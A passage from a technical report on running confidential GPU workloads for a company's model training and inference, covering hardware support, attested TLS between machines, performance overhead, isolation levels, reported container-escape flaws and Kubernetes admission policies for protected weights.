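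Sharing one GPU between jobs is harder than combining several GPUs. In normal mode, several jobs can take turns on one GPU, or a feature called Multi-Instance GPU can split it into separate parts. Google Cloud's *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes* rules out both on confidential nodes, and CENSUS also found Multi-Instance GPU unavailable in confidential configurations. A model that needs a tenth of an H100's memory therefore occupies the whole GPU.

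### What current hardware and clouds support

These limits change within months. In August 2025, NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* listed support for the B200 with only one GPU per confidential VM. The early-access version of NVIDIA's confidential containers worked only with AMD processors and a single Hopper GPU. Version 1.0 supports Intel TDX and several GPUs per VM, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. The table combines NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* list as of late November 2026 with the machine types in Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*.

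| Hardware or service | GPUs in one confidential VM | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, standard confidential mode | One | None |
| H100 or H200, Protected PCIe | All eight in the machine | Unencrypted |
| B200 | One or several | Encrypted |
| RTX Pro 6000 | One | None |
| Google Cloud A3 High | One H100 | None |
| Google Cloud G4 | One RTX PRO 6000 | None |

NVIDIA's pages differ on when all GPUs on a host must go to a single VM. The release notes require this when a VM uses several GPUs. The platform list requires it even for single-GPU use, which would rule out eight small confidential VMs on an eight-GPU machine. That arrangement is worth checking with NVIDIA first.

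Our company could not run its fine-tuning job on Google Cloud. Besides the limit of one GPU, Google states that confidential GPU machines do not support clusters for multi-node workloads. Its managed Kubernetes service accepts only the H100 type. Customers who configure the nodes themselves must use Spot, preemptible or flex-start machines. Google can take back Spot and preemptible machines at short notice, which is a particular problem for a long training job.

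The strength of the proof also depends on the processor technology. Google Cloud's *Release notes* record that the G4 type became generally available in August 2026 with AMD SEV, which is older than SEV-SNP. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* explains that either dedicated hardware or a software-based virtual TPM signs the VM's evidence, depending on the technology. The virtual TPM signs it under plain SEV, so a G4 customer has to trust Google's software for the processor's half of the proof, however strong the GPU's half is.

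Protection is expanding from single machines to racks. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, at close to unencrypted speed. A job that fits in one rack could then avoid some of the networking problems that arise between two separate machines. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius and others among the cloud companies adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

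### How two machines verify each other

Before the company's two VMs exchange any fine-tuning data, each must verify the other, a process called mutual attestation. C8s, for example, connects its nodes through a mesh of attested TLS connections. TLS is the protocol that normally encrypts web traffic.

In a TLS 1.3 handshake, the client picks a secret number x and sends X = g^x, and the server picks y and sends Y = g^y. Both can compute g^(xy) and derive the connection's encryption keys from it, but an eavesdropper who sees only X and Y cannot. The server also signs the handshake with a long-lived certificate key to prove its name.

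The certificate proves who the server is, and attestation proves what software a machine runs. If the two checks concern different machines, an attacker can carry out what Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, call an endpoint-substitution relay. The victim connects to the attacker's machine, which reads the data, passes it to the genuine service and returns the answer, so the job runs normally and nobody notices the theft.

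They describe two sets of resources, either of which is enough for the attack:

- The attacker has the service's TLS credential and access to an environment that passes the attestation policy but lets the attacker read the data.
- The attacker has the service's TLS credential and a copy of the secret key that the attestation evidence vouches for. An ordinary computer is then sufficient.

Many designs make the second attack easier than it looks by putting a hash of the certificate key in the attestation report. The same key then proves the server's name and ties the connection to the evidence, so an attacker who steals it has both resources. The attacker can choose a new y, sign the handshake with the stolen key and present evidence that still applies. A fresh nonce does not help if the attacker can forward it to the genuine machine, because the machine's answer is tied to the same key.

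TLSLatch, the system that Gu, Chen and colleagues built, ties the evidence to the current connection instead. The server's attestation report contains

b = H(server role, group, Y)

where H is a hash function and "group" identifies the mathematical setting of the key exchange. The client computes b from the Y it received and compares the two. An attacker with a stolen certificate key is now stuck. If the attacker substitutes a Y of their own, no approved machine will attest to it. If they forward the genuine Y, they do not know y and cannot decrypt the traffic.

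Two small programs outside the TLS software do this work, so applications don't need to change. One runs in the server's VM and attests to a Y only if it saw an active local connection send it. The other runs on the client and holds back outgoing data until the evidence passes, after which traffic flows normally. For mutual attestation, the client's VM also produces evidence for X, with a different role label so that nobody can use one side's evidence for the other.

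TLSLatch does not stop the first attack. If an attacker has the credential and an approved environment that leaks data, every check succeeds. The company therefore has to control who receives the job's certificates and approve only images that give nobody access to the data. The security argument also depends on a full handshake, so users have to disable TLS session resumption. A connection keeps its original approval even if it stays open for weeks.

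Gu, Chen and colleagues measured the delay between two VMs, without GPUs, on processors from Hygon, a Chinese make with its own confidential VM technology. Exchanging 1 KB each way took 2.19 milliseconds with ordinary TLS and 8.88 milliseconds with mutual attestation. For 64 MB each way, the times were 193.56 and 207.93 milliseconds, since most of the added delay comes at the start of the connection. This delay is negligible for a training job with a few long connections.

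The overhead would be noticeable in an inference service with many short connections. With 64 simultaneous clients and only the server attesting, TLSLatch handled 271 requests per second. A batch mode, which attests to many connections at once, handled 2,894, close to the speed of ordinary TLS. However, the oldest connection in each batch waited between four and five seconds for confirmation, and the data had already gone out by then. Batch mode is therefore unsuitable for sending weights or keys, which cannot be recalled if attestation fails.

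### What the protection costs

Published figures for the performance overhead of confidential GPUs range from about 1% to more than 60%. They measure different things, and software settings affect the overhead more than the hardware does.

The 1% figure from EnclaveX refers to attestation time, not the speed of the model. Schambach and colleagues ran 100 attestations on a TDX server with one H200. Verifying the VM and GPU took 1.161 seconds on average, and the application check added 0.015 seconds, or 1.27%. The verifier ran on the same host, so these times exclude network delays. Because the server was a pre-production model, the test also skipped both Intel's check of the quote and the GPU measurements that Trustee did not recognise. A complete check over a network would take longer.

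In EnclaveX's inference tests with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, confidential mode itself caused a much larger slowdown. Schambach and colleagues report an overhead of 35.0% to 62.8% in tokens per second and 35.2% to 73.9% in the time between tokens. The throughput percentages probably use the slower, confidential speed as their base, because a 62.8% fall from normal speed would have raised the time between tokens by about 170%. In that case, throughput was about 26% to 39% lower than in normal mode. The overhead was highest when the GPU handled one request at a time.

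*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found smaller losses, of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models. Asad and Grunseid (2026) give the most detailed explanation of such differences in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They compared confidential and normal mode on one server with eight B200s and kept everything else the same. Both work for Confidential.ai, the vendor behind C8s, so they have an interest in reporting small losses, but they also publish unfavourable figures.

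| Workload | Source | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| One H200, Llama 3.1 8B | Schambach and colleagues | Probably 26% to 39% less throughput |
| One B200, Qwen3 8B, standard software | Asad and Grunseid | 34% to 39% less throughput |
| One B200, Qwen2.5 72B, modified software | Asad and Grunseid | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | Asad and Grunseid | About 3% less throughput |
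| Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | Asad and Grunseid | 14% less throughput |
| Eight B200s, training a 41B model, 16-bit | Asad and Grunseid | 13% more time per step |
| Eight B200s, training a 41B model, 8-bit | Asad and Grunseid | 24% more time per step |

On one GPU, most of the slowdown in confidential mode comes from sending commands. Starting one operation took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 in normal mode. The serving program vLLM sends about 185 such commands in each token-generation step, which adds roughly 2.3 milliseconds to the usual 4.5. Recording the whole sequence and submitting it as one command removes nearly all of this delay. In a synthetic test, it cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

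Confidential mode causes a second delay because the program must wait while each new token is copied back to the CPU. Moving that copy to a separate thread solves the problem, but Asad and Grunseid found that standard releases of serving software did not yet do this. A company that installs one of these releases could therefore lose a third of its throughput and wrongly blame the hardware.

With several GPUs, the remaining overhead comes mainly from NVLink encryption, which reduced bandwidth by 10% to 18%. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, so the overhead per token is lower when the answer is long. Using four GPUs instead of eight for MiniMax-M2.7 halved the performance loss to 1.5% and still delivered 94% of the throughput. During training, the GPUs exchange data throughout. Asad and Grunseid summarise the training overhead as 10% to 13%, but that range leaves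 out their 8-bit result of 24%.

None of these studies measured training across two confidential machines, which is what our company needs. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the VM's memory on both machines, with extra encryption and copying. The company should therefore expect more overhead than the single-machine figures show, and should run its own test before signing a contract. New standards for trusted devices would let the GPU and network card access the VM's private memory securely. Linux gained initial support in February 2026, but according to Gu, Valdez and colleagues, version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still used staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell.

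### Joining, failure and replacement

Suppose each of the company's two machines has eight B200s, and call their VMs A and B. Each VM boots, checks its GPUs and sends the key broker its TDX quote and eight GPU reports. The quote's 64-byte field holds a hash of the GPU reports, the broker's nonce and a public key the VM has just created. If everything matches, the broker uses that public key to send the VM a certificate for this job.

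The certificate is needed because measurements do not identify a customer. Another tenant could start the same public VM image on the same kind of hardware and get identical measurements. A and B therefore check each other's certificate as well as the evidence for their connection. The broker should release the key to the weights only when both have passed, since neither can start the job alone. Schedulers can apply a similar all-or-nothing rule to placement.

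Three days later, one of B's GPUs fails. The approved configuration requires eight GPUs in one VM, so the job loses the whole machine, and A stops at the next exchange of data. The company revokes B's certificate so that B can't rejoin after an unchecked repair and an attacker who has copied its key can't take its place.

The rental firm offers a replacement, C. Its processor and GPUs have different signing keys from B's, but its measurements should be the same. If the company's policy accepts any genuine device with approved measurements, C can join immediately. A policy that lists individual devices protects better against unknown machines, but the job has to wait until someone adds C to the list. A sensible compromise is to enrol a few spare machines before training begins. If C has newer GPU firmware, the verifier also needs NVIDIA's reference values for that version.

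C then goes through the same steps as B, with a new nonce, key and certificate. A cannot reuse its approval of B, because that approval covered a connection that no longer exists. Both VMs load the last saved version of the weights. They should compare its hash with one the company recorded, because whoever runs the storage could return an older version encrypted with the same key.

Verification adds little time to the interruption. Attestation takes seconds. Encrypted transfers reach about 10 GB per second for each GPU, so loading 80 GB onto every GPU takes around eight seconds if storage can keep up. Repeating the training done since the last save will usually take much longer.

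## What levels of isolation can a job be given, and what does each one separate?

A machine can pass every attestation check and still run two customers' containers on one kernel. Before the company approves any measurements, it has to decide what the approved software must keep apart. An isolation profile records that decision in five parts:

- **Kernel:** which operating system kernel handles the job's system calls (its requests to open files, send data or start processes), and who else uses that kernel.
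- **Memory:** whether neighbouring jobs or the host's administrator can read the job's memory.
- **Devices:** which GPUs the job can use, how they connect to each other, and whether another job uses them too.
- **Network:** which machines and services the job can reach, and which can reach it.
- **Storage:** which disks and directories the job can open, and who holds their encryption keys.

How a job runs, for example in a container or a VM, largely determines how its kernel, memory and devices are isolated, but network and storage isolation need separate settings. A confidential VM that saves its weights to an unencrypted shared disk exposes them, even if it protects its memory well. Network rules based on IP addresses can also fail silently, because Kubernetes reuses addresses and a rule written for one tenant's pod may later apply to another's. In KubeFM's *GPU Containers as a Service*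 (2026), Landon Clipp, an engineer who built a multi-tenant GPU platform, recommends basing rules on a workload's Kubernetes identity instead.

### What each level still shares

| Level | What the job shares with others on the machine | Can the host's administrator read its memory? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The kernel, the GPU driver and the container software | Yes |
| Container with user namespaces and system-call filters | The same, but the job can make fewer system calls and has no administrator rights on the host | Yes |
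| gVisor | The host kernel, behind an intermediary, and the GPU driver | Yes |
| VM per pod | The hypervisor and parts of the host kernel, such as its networking code | Yes |
| Confidential VM per pod | The same as for an ordinary VM | No |
| Confidential VM per node | One guest kernel with the other pods in the VM | No |
| Whole machine per tenant | Nothing with other tenants, except the provider's network, storage and management systems | Yes, unless the job also runs in a confidential VM |

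Linux isolates an ordinary container with namespaces, which limit what a process can see, and cgroups, which limit how much memory and processor time it can use. A user namespace adds some protection by mapping the container's administrator to an unprivileged user on the host. A system-call filter, seccomp on Linux, blocks calls the job should not need.

These measures reduce the number of ways to attack the kernel, but a flaw in a permitted call defeats them all. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) describes a flaw in the sockets that programs on one machine use to communicate with each other. The default filters in Docker and Kubernetes allow these sockets, so an attacker inside a container could reach the flaw and take control of the host. The kernel's developers fixed the flaw on August 6, but Ubuntu had not shipped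 the fix by September 23, when working exploit code was already public. The security firm DepthFirst, which published the code, advises operators to give each untrusted workload its own kernel.

gVisor, a sandbox from Google, handles most of a container's system calls itself and passes only a limited set to the host kernel. It suits ordinary programs better than GPU jobs. Clipp explains that NVIDIA changes the interface to its driver between releases, so Google has to update gVisor for each one and supports only a handful of GPUs. GPU commands also still end up in the host's driver, which the intermediary cannot replace.

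Kata Containers, an open-source project, starts a small VM with its own kernel for each pod. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control only of a VM that contains their own pod. KubeVirt, another project, runs full VMs in a Kubernetes cluster. Anthony (2026) reports in *Confidential computing and AI agents push KubeVirt VMs forward* that its maintainers now want it to isolate AI agents too.

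A VM still depends on the host for services such as networking. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports a flaw in the host kernel's networking code that let a VM read about 32 bytes of host memory with each packet it sent. A researcher demonstrated the leak on the live service of the cloud company Vercel, which runs each customer's code in its own small VM. The researcher also used the flaw to take over the host on test machines.

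An attacker who takes over the host has the powers of a hostile cloud operator, so only a confidential VM would still protect a neighbour's memory. In a 2025 talk summarised by the online magazine Superuser, NVIDIA's Zvonko Kaiser made the similar point that software sandboxes limit the damage an attack can do but depend on the host being trustworthy.

Renting a whole machine prevents most attacks between tenants because no other customer's jobs run on it. It does not protect a job from the provider's administrators, so it can complement a confidential VM but not replace one.

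### What the Container Toolkit flaws exposed

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to GPUs. It runs on the host with administrator rights and prepares each container before the container's program starts, so a flaw in the toolkit puts the whole host at risk. NVIDIA fixed three serious flaws in it between September 2024 and July 2025.

The cloud security company Wiz found the first and estimated that it affected more than 35% of cloud environments. A malicious container image could make the toolkit expose the host's entire file system to the container. The access was read-only, but it included the channels that control the container runtime, and an attacker could use those to take over the machine. On a shared cluster, the attacker could then reach the data and secrets of other applications on the same node, and perhaps across the whole cluster.

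NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024, but Trend Micro later judged it incomplete, and The Hacker News' *NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability* (2025) describes a way around the fix. NVIDIA attributed this second flaw to a gap between checking something and using it. If a program checks where a file path leads and opens it a moment later, an attacker may be able to redirect the path in between. Version 1.17.4 fixed the flaw in February 2025.

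The third flaw arose because one of the toolkit's setup programs, which runs with full rights on the host, accepted settings from the container image, so the image's author could control what the program did. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, the flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7 and gave a malicious container full control of the host. Operators could upgrade the toolkit or turn off the setup step.

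Attestation would not have revealed any of these flaws, because the vulnerable toolkit was the approved version at the time.

Giving each pod its own VM would have contained the damage from a malicious image. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Kata Containers*, NVIDIA's installation software puts the GPU driver and Container Toolkit on nodes for ordinary containers. It puts neither on nodes for Kata pods, because the host hands the GPU directly to the pod's VM. Even if that VM contained a vulnerable toolkit, a malicious image could take over only that VM, whereas in a confidential VM that holds a whole node it could take over every pod.

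Attackers have also exploited GPU software in practice. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* describes an intrusion at South Korea's National AI Data Center, which its operator, NHN Cloud, disclosed on December 6, 2026. The attacker used a flaw in an NVIDIA driver to reach a container, and malicious code later turned up on some of the hypervisors. NHN Cloud has not named the driver version or the flaw, so other operators cannot yet check whether they are exposed.

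### How GPU sharing changes each level

A cluster can assign a whole GPU to one job, or share it between jobs through time-slicing (taking turns), Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) or NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS). Kubernetes' *Guides* for its NVIDIA driver cover MPS, which lets programs in several containers use the GPU at the same time.

These modes differ in how well they separate jobs on the GPU. Under time-slicing and MPS, jobs compete for one pool of GPU memory, and under MPS a fault in one program can stop the others. MIG separates memory and processing in hardware. But in every mode, containers on one machine use the same GPU driver in the same kernel, even when each has its own GPU. Giving a container a whole GPU therefore does not isolate it as well as a VM would.

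When each pod runs in its own VM, the GPU mode also affects how much host software must be trusted. Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata* compares two modes. Passthrough gives one VM exclusive use of a physical GPU and bypasses NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager, which runs on the host. vGPU lets VMs share a GPU through that manager, so isolation between them also depends on it.

Support for these options is uneven. Kaiser described Kata pods that use MIG or a time-sliced share of a GPU. But in its instructions for version 25.10 of its installation software, NVIDIA allows only one GPU per Kata VM, in passthrough mode, and describes the feature as a preview. NVIDIA's separate product for confidential containers supports several GPUs per VM.

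Confidential VMs leave the fewest options for sharing a GPU. The GPU ties its protected memory to a single VM, so two confidential VMs cannot time-share it. Asad and colleagues say that pods inside one VM can still share its GPUs by time-slicing, MPS or MIG, but some services restrict this. Google Cloud's confidential nodes, for example, allow neither time-slicing nor MIG.

#### Why NVLink needs its own partitions

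Suppose a provider splits an eight-GPU machine between two tenants, giving each tenant's VM four GPUs. The hypervisor controls which VM can reach each GPU over PCIe. But NVLink, which lets GPUs read and write each other's memory, connects all eight through switches that the hypervisor's PCIe rules do not cover. Unless the provider also divides the NVLink network, one tenant's GPUs could have a path to the other's.

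NVIDIA's Fabric Manager divides the NVLink network by programming the switches' routing tables so that GPUs in different partitions cannot exchange data. Whoever controls this program can change the partitions, so tenants must not run it. Clipp's platform put it in a separate VM that the provider trusted and no tenant could enter. Clipp found that the PCIe wiring differs between Supermicro's and NVIDIA's eight-GPU servers, so a provider has to work out which GPU in a VM corresponds to which position on the NVLink network for each server model. An error could put a tenant's GPU in someone else's partition.

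On the newest systems, NVLink also runs between nodes. In Kubernetes, a job claims a channel for this traffic through an object called a ComputeDomain. The job's isolation boundary must then cover every node in the domain.

### One confidential VM per node or per pod

A confidential VM can contain a whole Kubernetes node, with all its pods, or a single pod. Asad and colleagues support both in C8s and compare them in detail.

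| | Confidential VM per node | Confidential VM per pod |
|---|---|---|
| GPU sharing | Possible between pods in the VM, where the platform allows it | Whole GPUs for each pod, or whole partitions where the hardware supports them |
| Start time of a pod | Seconds | A VM boot on top, plus tens of seconds if a cloud provider has to create the VM |
| Extra memory | Little, since pods share one kernel and one set of agents | Typically a few hundred megabytes per pod |
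| Tenancy | One tenant per node | Several tenants can use the same node |
| Evidence | The node's report combined with a hash of the pod's workload | The pod's own report |

The memory overhead matters more when pods are small. At 300 MB per pod, a hundred small pods would need 30 GB before doing any work, while one large inference pod would need only 300 MB on a machine whose GPUs alone have more than a terabyte of memory.

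A pod starts within seconds on a confidential node only because the node's VM is already running with its GPUs attached. The per-node design boots the VM and attaches the GPUs once, while the per-pod design repeats both steps whenever a pod restarts. A provider can keep spare VMs ready, but then pays for idle machines.

The strongest argument for giving each pod its own VM is that it makes attestation evidence more reliable. On a confidential node, the processor attests to the node, and a service inside the node attests to each pod. A pod that exploits the shared kernel may be able to take over that service and obtain a certificate for unapproved software. When each pod has its own VM, the processor signs a separate report for each one, so a compromised pod cannot issue attestations for other pods.

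The launch measurement in that report does not include the container image, because the VM downloads the image after booting. Asad and colleagues describe two ways for the approved software inside the VM to check the image. The owner can put a list of permitted image hashes into the measured configuration, which gives the strongest guarantee but changes the measurement with every new image. The owner can instead put a public key there, and the VM then accepts any image signed with the matching private key. A third technique encrypts the image and releases its key only to an approved VM, which keeps the image secret but does not prove to a verifier which image is running.

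The per-pod design also works on clusters without confidential nodes. The cluster has the cloud provider create a separate confidential VM for each pod, and the ordinary node only manages it. Asad and colleagues warn that running such a cluster resembles managing a fleet of VMs, with its own quotas and failures. They make the per-pod design their default, but the same cluster can also use the per-node design, which they suggest for a single tenant with heavy, steady workloads, whose pods pose less risk to each other.

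### Slow starts and missing tools

Large GPU VMs can take a very long time to boot. On Clipp's platform, VMs with eight GPUs took more than 30 minutes.

Much of the delay comes from mapping the large block of addresses through which each GPU exposes its memory. Before another device can use these addresses, the host must enter them in the tables of the IOMMU, the hardware that controls which memory each device can reach. If the kernel handles a 64 GB block in 4 KB pages, it must process almost 17 million of them. The VM's firmware and operating system may also switch the block off and on several times during startup, and the host repeats the work each time.

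Linux developers reduced the delay by processing the pages in much larger groups. *[SRU][P][PATCH 0/6] vfio*, a set of changes for Ubuntu's kernel, cut the boot time of a VM on an NVIDIA DGX H100 server from over five minutes to under 30 seconds. The VM had four GPUs, according to *ACK*, a reply on the same mailing list. Clipp cut the boot time of the eight-GPU VMs to minutes with newer kernels, IOMMUFD (a newer Linux interface to the IOMMU), and "cold plugging", which attaches the GPUs before the VM starts. Kata Containers' *NVIDIA GPU passthrough and Kata QEMU* also describes cold plugging, in which Kata finds the address of the assigned GPU and launches the VM with the GPU attached.

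In July 2026, Yang, in *[PATCH] hw/vfio*, still measured about 8.5 seconds to map one 64 GB block, and proposed that QEMU stop repeating the work unnecessarily. At that speed, mapping one block for each of eight GPUs takes 68 seconds, and doing so three times takes more than three minutes. An inference service on such VMs cannot add a copy within seconds when demand rises, so its operator needs to keep spare capacity running.

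Passthrough also prevents the host's tools from accessing the GPU. Most of NVIDIA's Kubernetes software relies on a driver on the host, and Clipp had to scan the PCI bus to tell Kubernetes which GPUs a node had. NVIDIA lists a GPU monitoring tool for nodes that run ordinary containers but not for nodes that run Kata pods. The rental firm may therefore not notice a failing GPU until the customer reports it, unless approved software inside the VM passes on the GPU's health data.

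Performance can also suffer if the VM hides the machine's layout. Fast transfers between GPUs and network cards depend on which devices share a PCIe switch. Kaiser says Kata can reproduce the host's layout inside the VM so that drivers find the fast routes.

### A profile for the running example

Our company should choose one confidential VM per pod and give each pod all eight GPUs of a machine.

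| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Kernel | A separate kernel for the pod, with a system-call filter for the containers inside |
| Memory | Encrypted by the processor, with debug mode off |
| Devices | All eight GPUs in confidential mode and every NVLink connection between them |
| Network | Incoming user requests; outgoing connections only to the key broker, attestation services, storage and, during fine-tuning, the other machine's VM |
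| Storage | Encrypted volumes whose keys come from the company's broker, and no directories shared with the host |

The model fills all eight GPUs and leaves nothing to share, so the usual argument for a confidential node, better use of the GPUs, doesn't apply here. The extra memory is negligible. The slower start matters little for a service that runs for weeks or a training job that runs for days, but the company should allow for it when planning how quickly a failed machine must be back in service.

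The per-pod design has another advantage because the rental firm runs the cluster and will want its own logging and monitoring pods on every machine. On a confidential node, these pods would share a kernel with the model, so the company would have to review and approve each one. With a VM per pod, they stay outside the model's VM. The web server that decrypts users' requests sees every prompt, so it has to run either in the model's pod or in another confidential VM.

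The company should list the exact hashes of its container images in the measured configuration. It uses only a few images and rarely updates them, so adding a new reference value for each update takes little work. A signing key would be more convenient but would also require a minimum version, as with signed VM images.

If the company later wants to serve a dozen small models of its own, dedicating at least one GPU to each would waste most of the hardware. Running them together on a confidential node reserved for them would be better, if the platform permits GPU sharing in confidential mode.

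## How does Kubernetes check a pod and choose its node?

Kubernetes enforces an isolation profile in three places. Admission rules limit what a pod may request, the scheduler limits which nodes it can run on, and the chosen node runs a few checks of its own. We assume for now that the rental firm runs the control plane honestly, since a dishonest administrator could change any of these rules.

Several of the relevant features are new. As of early December 2026, the current Kubernetes release is v1.37, and v1.38 is due on December 16.

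### From request to running pod

To start its inference service, the company submits a Deployment, an object that sets how many identical pods Kubernetes should keep running. The API server authenticates the employee who sends it, for example with a certificate or token. It then checks that the employee may create Deployments in the chosen namespace, a named division of the cluster with its own permissions and policies.

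A controller in the control plane then creates the pod under its own account, so an admission rule that tests the requester's name tests the controller's name, not the employee's. If a rule rejects the pod, it does so after the employee's command has succeeded, and the error appears only in the cluster's event records.

The pod first goes through mutating admission, the round of checks that may alter a request. Some checks are built into the API server. For others, called webhooks, the API server sends the request to a separate service and applies its response. A monitoring product might use a webhook to add a logging container to every pod.

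Validating admission comes second, so it checks the altered pod. If the company permits only its own images, this check rejects the pod because of the added logging container. The rejection is right because the container would have run inside the model's VM.

| Validating rule | Where it runs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pod Security Standards | In the API server | Only three fixed levels |
| CEL policy | In the API server | It can read the request but cannot contact other services |
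| Webhook | In a separate service | It stops working when the service is down |

The Pod Security Standards block privileged containers, access to the host's files and similar risks. An administrator assigns each namespace one of three levels: privileged, baseline or restricted. Skraga (2023), in *How to bypass admission webhooks and have a giant security hole*, objects that the levels are too coarse, because a pod that needs one capability beyond baseline needs the privileged level, which permits almost everything. The levels also do not cover the pod's runtime or the origin of its image, so the company needs its own policy. The Common Expression Language (CEL) is a small language for writing the conditions in such a policy.

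If no rule rejects the pod, the API server stores it in etcd with no node assigned. The scheduler then picks a node and binds the pod to it. Before the container runtime starts the pod's containers, the kubelet on that node repeats some of the scheduler's checks, such as whether the node has enough free resources and the labels the pod requires.

### A policy for protected weights

A pod selects its runtime by naming a RuntimeClass, an object that points to a configuration of the container runtime on the node. Following NVIDIA's early-access instructions for confidential containers installs two classes. `kata-qemu-nvidia-gpu` starts an ordinary VM for the pod, and `kata-qemu-nvidia-gpu-snp` starts a confidential VM on AMD hardware. The name of the confidential class for Intel TDX, which the company's machines use, ends in `-tdx`. A pod that names no class normally runs as an ordinary container,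 so the policy has to require the right class.

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: protected-weights.static.k8s.io
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      resources: ["pods", "pods/ephemeralcontainers"]
  variables:
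  - name: signedImages
    expression: >-
      ["registry.example.com/serve@sha256:aaaa...",
       "registry.example.com/train@sha256:bbbb..."]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      has(object.spec.runtimeClassName) &&
      object.spec.runtimeClassName == "kata-qemu-nvidia-gpu-tdx"
    message: "Protected weights require a confidential VM"
  - expression: >-
      object.spec.containers.all(c, c.image in variables.signedImages) &&
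      (!has(object.spec.initContainers) ||
       object.spec.initContainers.all(c, c.image in variables.signedImages)) &&
      (!has(object.spec.ephemeralContainers) ||
       object.spec.ephemeralContainers.all(c, c.image in variables.signedImages))
    message: "Image is not on the signed list"
  - expression: >-
      request.operation != "CREATE" || !has(object.spec.nodeName)
    message: "The scheduler must choose the node"
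---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: protected-weights-binding.static.k8s.io
spec:
  policyName: protected-weights.static.k8s.io
  validationActions: ["Deny"]
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: protected-weights
```

A CEL policy cannot fetch a signature from an image registry or verify one. The company therefore verifies each image's signature at release, then adds the image's full hash to the list. A webhook service such as Kyverno can instead verify the signature at every request, but then the company depends on that service being available.

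The policy covers updates because Kubernetes allows changes to the image of an existing pod, so a user could otherwise submit an approved image and swap it afterwards. The entry `pods/ephemeralcontainers` covers debugging containers that someone adds to a running pod. However, if the company deletes a hash from the list while pods still use that image, the policy blocks later updates to those pods, including the update that cleans up after a finished job. The old hash should therefore stay on the list until its pods are gone.

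The second object applies the policy to every pod in one namespace. Selecting pods by a label would be weaker, because users label their own pods and could leave that label out. But a user with access to another namespace can start a pod there without meeting these rules, so the key broker still has to refuse any pod whose evidence does not match.

The separation between namespaces has also failed. The newsletter Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026* (2026) reported a flaw in the controller for StatefulSets, a type of workload whose pods have fixed names. A user who could write two kinds of object in one namespace could make the controller create a pod in another, so someone confined to a strict namespace might have started a pod in a laxer one. Version 1.37.1 fixed the flaw.

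Satisfying the policy shows only that a pod has named the right runtime. The policy would not detect a node configured to start an ordinary container under that name, but evidence from inside the VM would.

### When a webhook is down

Each webhook has a failure policy that applies when its service does not respond in time. "Fail" rejects the request, and "Ignore" lets it through without that webhook's check.

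Suppose the company verifies signatures with a webhook, and the webhook is down from 14:00 to 14:20. Under "Ignore", a pod submitted at 14:10 skips the signature check and keeps running after 14:20, because admission control does not recheck stored pods. An attacker who can crash the webhook can also choose when the check is skipped. Under "Fail", running pods continue, but if a machine breaks at 14:05, the replacement for a pod on it must wait 15 minutes. The wait is the better choice for protected weights. But the webhook's own pods need an exemption, or a crashed webhook would block its own restart.

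A webhook with too broad a scope can intercept the requests a Kubernetes cluster uses to check identities and permissions. If the webhook fails, it can lock the cluster out of its own authentication system. *KEP-5793*, a Kubernetes design document, describes this problem and a change that makes webhooks skip those requests by default from v1.37.

CEL policies run inside the API server, so they don't depend on a separate service being reachable. The company should use them for every check they can express and keep webhooks for checks that need outside information.

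### Policies that exist before the first request

If policies are created through the API, the API server can accept pods at cluster startup before those policies exist. The Kubernetes project warns that this gap can be significant when an operator restores a cluster from a backup or recovers from an etcd failure.

Manifest-based admission control, introduced in v1.36, closes the gap by loading policies from files before the API server accepts any request. The feature reached beta in v1.37, and according to the Kubernetes project, these policies also keep working while etcd is unavailable. Their names must end in `.static.k8s.io`, as in the example above. They cannot refer to other objects in the cluster, so the example includes the list of hashes in the policy itself, and a webhook configured in a file needs a fixed URL.

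If the file is invalid at startup, the API server refuses to start. If a later change makes it invalid, the server logs the error and continues with the previous version. For example, if the company removes a compromised image from the list but makes a typing error that invalidates the file, the image stays admissible until someone notices the log entry or the failed-reload metric.

Clusters often run several API servers, and each reads its own copy of the files. A server normally detects a change at once, but on some file systems it relies on a check that runs every minute by default. One server may therefore briefly accept an image that another rejects. Kubernetes publishes a hash of each server's configuration so operators can find servers whose configurations differ.

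Moving a mutating webhook into a file can also change its effect, because webhooks from files run before those created through the API. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending October 18, 2026* (2026) describes a new setting that lets administrators run the webhooks from files after the others or sort all webhooks by name.

The rental firm runs the API servers, so only the firm can install these files. The company should ask for their installation in the contract and test it by submitting a pod that the policy ought to reject.

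### Routes around admission and the scheduler

| Route | What it avoids | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Static pod | Admission and the scheduler | Anyone who can write to the node's directory for static pods |
| Container runtime socket | Admission and the scheduler | Anyone with access to the socket on the node |
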